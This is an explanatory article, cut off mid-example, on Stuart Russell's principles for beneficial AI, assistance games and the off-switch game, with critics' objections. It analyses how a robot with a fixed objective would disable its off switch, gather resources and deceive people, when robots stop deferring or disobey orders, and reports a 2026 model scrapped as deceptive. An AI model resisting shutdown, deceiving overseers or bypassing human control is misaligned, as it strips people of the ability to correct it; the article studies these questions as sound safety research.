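# Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines and their critics

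## The three principles and the assistance game behind them

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence with Peter Norvig. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles for designing machines that stay beneficial to people however capable the machines become. A machine should work to satisfy people's preferences, start out not knowing what they are, and learn about them from what people do, rather than pursue a fixed goal. The principles build on the assistance game, a mathematical model that Russell and colleagues at Berkeley introduced in 2016. Critics doubt that such a machine would stay under human control. They also dispute whether behaviour reveals preferences well enough, and whose preferences a machine should serve.

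### The standard model and King Midas

Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective for a machine and the machine finds actions that achieve it. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work similarly, minimizing a cost function or maximizing a reward that somebody else has supplied. In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell counts the model among the foundations of twentieth-century technology.

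Problems arise when the objective is wrong. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who rely on a machine they cannot easily interfere with should first make certain that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

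If a weak machine has the wrong objective, somebody can switch it off, correct the objective and try again. Russell worries that people will lose this remedy as machines become more capable. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than one that lets it stop. A robot able to compare the two will take steps to keep running. It needs no survival instinct to do this, because, as Russell put it in his January 2017 slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot has similar reasons to acquire extra resources, and even to deceive people about its objective until they can no longer interfere.

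This is a deduction about what a good optimizer would do, and it depends on the assumption that the machine optimizes a fixed objective. Russell's present-day example is less well supported. He argues that social media algorithms built to maximize clicks have learned to change their users, making them more extreme and so more predictable. In *Human Compatible* he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he writes only that the effect may be contributing to polarization, and the support he cites is a magazine article he co-wrote.

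### What the principles say

In Russell's 2019 wording, the first principle is "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." The third is "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Russell addresses the principles to researchers and developers. They are not laws for a machine to consult and obey, like the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, and a machine built on them need not contain any statement of them.

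Russell uses "preferences" to mean much more than tastes. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead, you could say which life you prefer, or that you do not mind. Your preferences are the ranking that such comparisons would produce, covering everything you care about, arbitrarily far into the future. Russell imagines the machine keeping a separate predictive model for each of the billions of people on Earth, rather than looking for one ideal set of values to apply to everybody. He admits that this account idealizes people, whose preferences change as they grow up, and that it leaves open how to trade one person's preferences against another's.

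The word "only" in the first principle means that the machine has no interests of its own, so it puts no value on its own existence. It might still protect itself, but only for people's sake, because a broken robot is no use to anyone or because its owner would have to pay for the repairs. Any built-in preference for self-preservation would add an incentive that is not fully aligned with human well-being.

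Under the second principle, the machine is uncertain about its objective, which gives it a reason to pay attention to people. If people shout at it to stop, it can treat this as evidence about the objective, whereas a machine that takes its objective as known would learn nothing relevant from the shouting. Russell's best-known conclusion, that a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off, depends on this uncertainty.

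The third principle ties preferences to something observable, since a preference that made no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. It also makes human behavior the machine's source of evidence about preferences, though the machine is not meant to copy that behavior. Russell's example is an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children to go to university. A machine that watches him should learn that he badly wants his children to get an education, and look for ways to help that harm nobody else. It should not learn to take bribes itself, and Russell remarks that criminologists do not become criminals by studying crime. He does allow that people who actively want others to suffer may need separate treatment.

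The wording took some time to settle. In the slides of January 2017, the machine maximizes "human values", and behaviour is the "best" source of information about them. Russell's essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, from about the same time, also uses "human values". By February 2019, in slides for another talk, Russell (2019) had changed "values" to "preferences", and the book explains why. In economics and AI, "value" means roughly how desirable anything is, but listeners took it to mean morality and asked whose values he planned to install. He thinks designers should avoid installing values, since they would probably get them wrong. The smaller change from "best" to "ultimate" strengthens the principle, because it implies that all other evidence about preferences leads back to behaviour.

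### From watching to assisting

Decision theory makes the principles precise. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, an action with a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70 per cent chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3. In decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

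In the standard model the machine knows the utility function, whereas Russell's machine assigns a probability to each of many candidate functions. Its probabilities before it sees a piece of evidence are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. Russell illustrates the update with a robot that watches a woman, Harriet, accept the window seat an airline has assigned her without checking whether an aisle seat is free. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior probability that she cares a lot about aisle seats is 50 per cent, and that 20 per cent of people who care skip the seat map, compared with 80 per cent of people who do not. The posterior probability that she cares is then 0.5 × 0.2 divided by (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 20 per cent.

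Russell came to this kind of inference in 1997, when he and two colleagues wanted to train simulated flies and cockroaches by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns behaviour from a reward signal. They had no idea what reward a cockroach maximizes. Russell realized that they already had the behaviour and needed to infer the reward from it. He presented this idea, called inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Pieter Abbeel, another Berkeley colleague, later used it to infer what expert pilots were trying to do when they flew aerobatics with model helicopters, and his system flew the manoeuvres better than the pilots did.

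Inferring what a person wants by watching them is not enough to help them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, identifies two problems. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up with the goal of getting coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the person's reward the robot's objective and letting the robot learn what that reward is. The second, harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as an expert who behaves as if the robot were not there. A person training a robot would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if its first attempts fail. Alan Fern and colleagues, in work published in 2014, had already modelled an assistant that helps a person towards a hidden goal, but they treated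 the person as part of the assistant's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player in the game, who can have a reason to teach the robot.

They called the result a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, and Russell now calls it an assistance game.

1. Chance draws a starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which fixes what the human cares about. Both players know the prior from which θ comes. Only the human sees θ itself.
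2. In each round both players see the current state, and each picks an action that the other can observe.
3. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
4. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the two actions, and the next round begins. Later payoffs count for less, by a fixed discount factor.

Each principle corresponds to a part of the game. The robot shares the human's payoff, so it has no separate interest. It can't see θ, so it is uncertain about that payoff, and it treats the human's actions as evidence about θ. When Russell says that the human knows θ, he means only that she acts as if she knew it, much as English speakers know the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule.

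### Why the uncertainty does not average out

Uncertainty about an objective does not by itself make a machine behave differently. If no more evidence can arrive, a robot that maximizes expected utility acts as if it were certain of a single utility function, the probability-weighted average of all the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for games in which the human acts first and the robot then acts alone. If the robot's posterior spreads θ evenly between 0 and 1/3, its best plan is the one it would follow if it knew that θ was 1/6. Russell suspects that this equivalence is one reason AI researchers, who had dealt with uncertainty about the world since the 1980s, ignored uncertainty about objectives.

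The equivalence no longer holds when the robot can still get more evidence. A robot that must act now can do no better than the single action with the highest average utility. If it can observe first, it can choose the best action for each possible observation, and its expected utility is the average over those choices. If observing does not itself lower utility, this average is never lower than what the robot would get by acting now, and it is higher whenever some possible observation would change its choice. The robot therefore has a reason to ask, wait or watch, which it would lose if it replaced its uncertainty with the average utility of each action.

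### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper and Russell's book both use the same small example, with the same figures. Harriet and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth t to her and a staple 1 − t, where t is between 0 and 1. The robot's prior treats every value of t as equally likely. Harriet goes first and makes either two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The robot sees what she made and then makes either 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

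Suppose the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips, to one of each by making 50 of each, and to two staples by making 90 staples. If she makes two paperclips, the pair ends up with 92 paperclips, worth 92t. If she makes one of each, they end up with 51 of each, worth 51, because a paperclip and a staple together are always worth 1. She should therefore make two paperclips only when 92t is more than 51, which happens when t exceeds about 0.554. By symmetry, she should make two staples only when t is below about 0.446, and one of each when t is between those values.

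The robot's replies must also be its best ones, given how she chooses. After two paperclips, its posterior is uniform from 0.554 to 1, with a mean of about 0.777, so 90 paperclips are worth about 70 on average, against 50 for the even split. After one of each, the mean is 0.5, and 90 of either item would be worth only 45. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

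If t = 0.52, Harriet on her own would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. With the robot watching, she makes one of each, giving up 0.04 so that the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. A robot that took her for an expert working alone would misread this, because such an expert makes one of each only when t is exactly 0.5. Her choice also signals her preferences to the robot, which understands the signal because it has worked out why she would send it.

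Averaged over all values of t, the pair gets 51.5 if the robot has to act without seeing what she did, 69 if she does what she likes best and the robot draws the right conclusions, and about 69.3 if she teaches. Nearly all the gain here comes from the robot watching her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly drawn reward settings and either three or ten features for the robot to learn. Demonstrations designed to teach beat expert demonstrations on every measure. However, an algorithm played the human, so the experiment measured what a calculating teacher could achieve, not what people do.

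Russell's claim that the paperclip game has only one equilibrium is not quite right. There is also a perverse equilibrium in which Harriet makes two staples to ask for paperclips and the robot interprets them that way. The payoff is slightly lower, but neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Two players who have never met must therefore settle on the same code, and the 2016 paper leaves this coordination problem to later work.

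### How far the model has been built

Solving even modest assistance games is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn one into a planning problem for a single agent, in which the robot's posterior and the current state contain all the information it needs from the past. But the number of actions to consider in that problem grew exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. It also removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human. Even so, games of this kind stayed small, with fewer than twenty possible goals.

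Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled the assistance game to about 10^400 possible goals. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, without being shown the plan. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or broken and loses one for each mistake. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it mostly learned to do nothing because its early guesses about where blocks belonged were usually wrong. In their own method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts what the human will do and what will earn reward, and a search procedure like that of the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to choose actions. They tested the assistants in 1,000 games on houses not seen in training, with a program that imitates human players in the human's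 role.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than without one. They found it much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation (similar to the first stages of chatbot training) and nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player knocked a block off a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant lowered the rest of the wall. These results are good evidence that assistance games can be solved at a useful size. They are weaker evidence about preferences in Russell's sense, because the researchers supplied the scoring rule and the collection of houses from which every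 goal came, and the assistant only had to find out which house was the goal.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026), which Russell also co-wrote, studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds and must learn to work together as they go. The human's preference may differ from round to round. The paper presents algorithms that run in reasonable time and whose average payoff approaches, over many rounds, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe to be different, turn out to be the same. The guarantee covers the worst case, and particular games may go much better. But it assumes that the assistant sees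 each round's true payoff, which is generous, since Russell himself insists that a reward signal from a person is only evidence about the payoff.

### Putting such a goal into a neural network

Another objection is that nobody knows how to give a deep neural network a goal of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares the uncertain goal to an instruction in a sealed envelope. The AI guesses that the instruction is to make paperclips, and stops when somebody tells it that this is wrong. The analogy assumes that the AI already has the goal of following the instruction, whatever it is. But engineers train a deep network by adjusting its numerical weights until its behaviour scores well, not by writing a goal into it, and more than one goal can produce good scores. A network could learn to serve the person, or to get approval from whoever reports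 on the envelope's contents.

Russell answers in the book that the job is to design machines that are both intelligent and safe, not to find a way to control an intelligent machine that already exists. "If that were the task, we would be toast," he writes. He also dismisses methods that guarantee we will not understand the result, such as brain emulation and simulated evolution. His answer is consistent, but if the most capable systems continue to be trained networks, the principles describe what their builders should want but not how to get it.

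AssistanceZero partly fills the gap, because a search procedure that programmers wrote and can read does the maximizing during training. But when Laidlaw and colleagues removed the search at test time, the network did just as well by itself, completing 80.2 per cent of the house. By then the skill was in the weights, and nobody can simply read the network's objective from those. The researchers also sketch how assistance games might replace the usual training of language models on human ratings, but that remains a proposal.

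### Russell on "alignment" in 2026

In early October 2026 Russell commented on OpenAI's decision to scrap a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026). According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that people think the only solution is a machine perfectly aligned with us, which knows exactly what we want, and that no one can build such a machine. He had started using the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. He also rejected the idea that developers can finish alignment once and then leave the system to run by itself, and he called for compulsory government certification of models before release, as for airliners.

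The tone has changed somewhat since the 2016 paper, which formally defined "the value alignment problem" and ended by looking forward to machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". But Russell's early essay already allowed that the machine may never become completely certain, and the second principle requires only that it act well while uncertain. A machine that had the complete and correct objective would be an ordinary standard-model machine, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls an unlikely special case. So the approach loses little by giving up on perfect alignment. The word "initially" in the second principle is more of a problem, because it leaves open how much uncertainty will remain after the machine has been learning for a long time.

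## Why uncertainty can make a machine accept being switched off

The coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch because it treats its objective as settled. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot whose objective is a person's utility but which is unsure what that utility is, using an assistance game reduced to a single decision. They proved that under certain conditions the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. Most of the later argument concerns those conditions.

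### The game and the theorem

The robot moves first and has three options for a planned action. It can take the action at once, which includes disabling the switch or otherwise bypassing the person's control. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, by telling her its plan and waiting for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to her, an amount that she knows but the robot doesn't. Both receive U if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't.

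Acting at once is worth the average of U under the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth 0. The incentive to defer is the expected value of deferring minus the larger of those two values. If this incentive is negative, the robot expects to do better by acting or switching itself off than by deferring.

The theorem assumes that the robot cares only about the person's utility, and that it gives some probability to the action helping her and some to it harming her. It also assumes that she stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Deferring to her is then better than acting, because she blocks the harmful cases, and better than switching off, because she allows the helpful ones. The robot's incentive to defer equals the smaller of the expected loss she would prevent and the expected gain she would allow. Both are above zero, so deferring is the robot's single best move, even if it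 is 99 per cent sure that the action is good.

The proof fails if her decision has nothing to do with U. A robot that treats the switch as something that goes off at random never does better by deferring than by taking the better of its other two moves. A robot without uncertainty gains nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and if there is any chance that she will decide wrongly, it prefers not to defer. The uncertainty need not be about her preferences. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that knew her utility function exactly could still lack some fact about the world that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous.

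### The hotel and the value of information

Russell illustrates the theorem with a robot that is deciding whether to book Harriet into an expensive hotel. In the version worked through by Neth (2025) in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the robot thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she agrees to a booking worth 30 on average, and a 40 per cent chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once because Harriet can refuse the bad bookings, which have a probability of 0.4 and an average loss of 20.

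If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The robot should still ask, but it gains only 0.5 by asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute their result to the value of observing before acting. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, for agents that maximize expected utility and update their beliefs correctly, evidence is always worth having when gathering it has no downside. Harriet's answer is evidence of this kind, because it reveals whether U is above or below zero. The more confident the robot is, the less likely her answer is to change its decision, so its incentive to ask shrinks. In the second hotel case, a small loss from asking or a small risk of a wrong answer would be enough to remove that incentive.

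### When people make mistakes

People do sometimes stop things that would have helped them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a noisily rational person, who lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 27 per cent of the time, but an action worth 50 less than 1 per cent of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

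σ² × (her responsiveness) − |μ| × (the chance that she corrects the robot).

Her responsiveness is how fast, on average, the chance that she approves rises with U. She corrects the robot when she decides the opposite of what it would have done alone. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because her corrections tend to come when they are needed, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they came at random.

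*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) turns this formula into a simple test, in which the robot is willing to defer only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). With β at 10 and σ at 20, it defers whenever μ is between −20 and 20. If further learning halves σ to 10, it defers only when μ is between −5 and 5. A robot that expects an action to be worth 10 would therefore ask the person when σ is 20 but act without asking when σ is 10, even though the person is no more error-prone. This result is close to the objection known as fully updated deference.

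Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could hardly judge whether it was acting correctly, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach.

A machine with no idea what a person wants cannot pick a sensible action to propose, so designers cannot secure deference by making it as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, a robot received a noisy reading of a customer's preferences and was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the reading justified. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

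### Whether robots should obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, models a person who gives a robot an order in every round, which the robot can follow or disobey. A robot that infers her preferences from all her orders so far, and then takes the action with the best expected result for her, will on average serve her at least as well as one that always obeys. It does better unless she is perfectly rational, in which case the two behave identically. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain for her by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns from her.

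This argument assumes that the robot has an accurate model of what the person giving the orders wants. In simulations by Milli and colleagues with ten possible actions, robots whose models left out things the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model made the robots more obedient and did no lasting harm. The researchers also tried having the robot obey the first ten orders regardless, while it checked whether any preferences in its model would make each order the best choice. If too many orders failed this check, the model was probably missing something, and the robot kept obeying.

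"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This is sensible, but it changes the source of the safety. In the off-switch theorem, the robot defers because its own calculation favours deferring, whereas here the designers add a rule of obedience because they do not trust that calculation.

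### Misleading answers

Neth asks what happens if Harriet's answer may fail to reflect what she wants. The robot might mishear her. She might be lying, deceiving herself, or answering strategically. Suppose that her answer is wrong with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth to her. In the second hotel case, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 + 0.1 × e × (−5) = 40.5 − 41e.

Booking at once is worth 40, so the robot stops asking once e exceeds about 1.2 per cent. In the first hotel case, asking is worth 18 − 26e and booking at once is worth 10, so the robot keeps asking until she is wrong about 31 per cent of the time. The incentive to ask therefore survives a fairly high error rate when the robot is really in doubt, but only a very low one when it is confident.

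The threshold is also low partly because Neth assumes that Harriet is as likely to refuse a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. If she is noisily rational instead, and so makes most of her mistakes about hotels she hardly cares about either way, the robot in the second case keeps asking unless her error rate reaches nearly 8 per cent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. In general, the robot asks her if the harm it expects her to prevent is greater than the benefit it expects her to turn down by mistake.

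In Neth's example the robot meets every condition of Good's theorem, so it still values information. It declines to defer because deferring commits it to doing what Harriet says, whereas merely learning her answer would leave it free to choose either option. If e is 2 per cent, a refusal leaves about a 16 per cent chance that she wants the hotel, and booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. The robot would therefore book whatever she said, so hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40, the same as not asking. Deferring is worth slightly less.

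Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior may be right to ignore a person who is probably mistaken, as with the toddler. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying the right objective, and specifying the right prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth's example, from Russell's book, is a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. A machine would go ahead without asking if it were confident enough that people would accept this and slightly doubted their answers.

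Neth also doubts that advanced machines would meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Designers might want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, or one that doesn't assign exact probabilities to things it knows little about. Either kind can have reason to turn down free information, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Real machines will also only approximate perfect updating, because nobody knows a fast general method for it. A machine that gives any probability to its own updating going wrong can sometimes rationally refuse to learn.

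These doubts are stronger objections to the claim that a machine will always accept being switched off than to the claim that it usually will. Neth allows that a machine might defer most of the time, but replies that a single failure could be irreversible and that nobody has shown such failures to be rare. He thinks anyone who wants provably beneficial AI faces a dilemma, because strong theorems need strong assumptions about how machines reason, and machines that fit those assumptions may never exist, while weaker assumptions prove very little.

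### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game the person knows exactly what the action is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each player private information instead, while keeping the person perfectly rational and the payoff shared. In their main example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code unrun is worth 0, and running it is worth:

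| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The pair averages 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any request concerns modern code, and she approves it only on version 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, more than any other pair of strategies achieves, so the best assistant for a perfectly rational person sometimes acts without asking her.

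Giving the human more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three software versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask if she can see only the first digit, and the pair's average payoff is 1. If she can see the full version number, the assistant should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. The extra digit lets her judge the first type well, but only if she knows that the assistant is asking about that type. The assistant can signal this only by not asking about the other type.

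The difficulty disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, because it can then always leave the decision to her. But when the researchers limited the number of messages, allowing one more sometimes made the assistant defer less. The limited case seems more realistic, because a very capable machine might be unable to explain all it knows to a person with limited time.

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant can be a concern even if it bypasses a person only when this raises her payoff in the model. That payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, so the strategy that maximizes it is not always the one she would want.

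### More rounds, and the cost of asking

The theorem also assumes that there is only one round and that answering takes the person no effort. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, considered a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. If the robot proposes one action and the person tells it to shut down, it learns that this action is bad. The other might still be good, so the robot stays on, does nothing for a round and then proposes the other. They found that this can be fixed simply by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "yes" and "shut down", because an order to shut down then implies that she sees nothing else worth doing.

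Freedman and Gleave found no similarly simple fix for the burden of answering the robot's questions. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless, so the best robot will sometimes act without asking. They add that the failures in their examples tend to be mild, with the robot pausing or choosing a cautious action, and seldom doing what the person has just forbidden.

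Agrawal and colleagues extended the game to several machines. Machines that would each defer alone also defer together if the value of their joint action is the sum of the values of their individual actions. In several cases where the individual actions interact, the machines stop deferring.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The original game gives the robot its beliefs about U. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) recasts it as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to one without it. Here the person's message is a set of choices between pairs of options, and the robot learns about her utility from these before it decides whether to defer. As in the original game, a robot never avoids supervision by a rational person, and if she makes mistakes,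 it accepts supervision only if it is uncertain about her utility. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that reduced 30 noisy choices to a single best estimate of her utility never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty often did.

Other researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to make a machine defer. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a machine five objectives in strict order of priority, with deference and keeping the off switch available ranked above the task. No amount of confidence about the task can outweigh an order to stop. However, such a machine treats obedience as a goal in itself, which conflicts with Russell's first principle that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences.

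## Whether preferences can be learned from behaviour

A machine that defers to people because it is unsure what they want needs some way of finding out. Under Russell's third principle, it learns this from their behaviour. But what people do also depends on what they believe, how far ahead they plan and what mistakes they tend to make, so the machine has to work these out together with their preferences.

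### A lost game of chess

Suppose a chess player loses a game. Most people would conclude that he wanted to win and played badly, but the same moves fit a player who wanted to lose and played well. Watching more of his games may not help, because he might want to lose those too.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what he wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all his biases and mistakes. His policy π is what he would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function fit him if p(R) = π. Every reward function fits him when paired with at least one planner, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. This holds even if the machine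 has a complete description of π, so further observation would not help.

Some pairs of preferences and ways of choosing that fit a chess player's moves are absurd. The player could be perfectly rational and want only to make the exact moves he makes. He could be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what he likes least, and want to avoid those moves. Or he could want nothing at all and make them anyway.

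Scientists often choose between explanations using Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits determines π, so it cannot be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so it is among the simplest possible. A sensible account needs more code because it must specify how strongly each bias affects the person in each situation. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

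Any sensible account of a player's goal and how he pursues it has an opposite that is about as simple. If the first account is that he wants to win but has certain weaknesses, reversing both his goal and the way he pursues goals gives a second account, in which he wants to lose but makes exactly the same moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the absurd pairs and the mirror image for any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. The mirror image alone causes trouble, because Bayes' rule moves probability only between hypotheses that predict different behaviour. A machine that starts out giving the sensible account and its mirror image equal probability will still do so after watching the player all his life. When it averages the two utility functions, they cancel out, so it has no reason to help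 him win or lose.

### Ways to narrow the possibilities

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about likely goals and rational behaviour that they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a machine given a few of them could learn the rest from data.

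Psychology can supply some of the assumptions needed to infer preferences from behaviour. One already in use is noisy rationality, the assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer but make random mistakes. It rules out a person who always chooses what he likes least. But many human mistakes are systematic, and a machine that allows only for random ones will treat a repeated mistake as a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their model and inferred people's biases and preferences together. This helps only with biases that the designers thought to include.

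A machine could also ask the player whether he wanted to win. But his answer is more behaviour, and a player who wanted to lose could lie and say "yes". The machine has to make the seemingly modest assumption that people are mostly truthful about what they want. People's accounts of themselves also shift. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed how people described their values, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

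The way a person reaches a decision sometimes reveals their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation is right, but a machine studying a human brain would first need to know which brain activity represents what.

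Another reply relies on deliberate teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. They have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, so she puts her block at the side.

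A robot that assumes she is an expert working alone learns little when she puts her block at the side, because someone building B would start there half the time. If its prior probability for A was 25 per cent, the posterior is 0.25 × 1 divided by (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40 per cent. The robot therefore puts its own block on top, and they end up with B. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, again making B. Whenever the prior for A is below a third, she cannot get shape A, wherever she puts her block.

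The robot does better if it assumes that she is teaching. Someone who wanted B could have shown it by starting on top, which is no use for A, so if she puts a block at the side, she must want A. The more rational the robot takes her to be, the closer its probability for A gets to 100 per cent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in one class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in one step, and the pair then does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. In these games, every goal has its own signal, which the person can send without giving anything up. Harriet's paperclip game is outside this class because she had to give up a little to teach.

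This is a clear improvement on a robot that the person cannot steer. But the proof assumes that the teacher is ideally rational and that the robot already has the right goal on its list. It also does not solve the chess problem, because the robot must assume that the teacher is trying to get the shape she wants, and an anti-rational teacher would send the opposite signals.

### When the built-in assumptions are wrong

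A machine cannot learn preferences without built-in assumptions, so its designers need to know what it will do if some of those assumptions are wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through an example. A machine can take a safe action, worth 1 to a person, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which.

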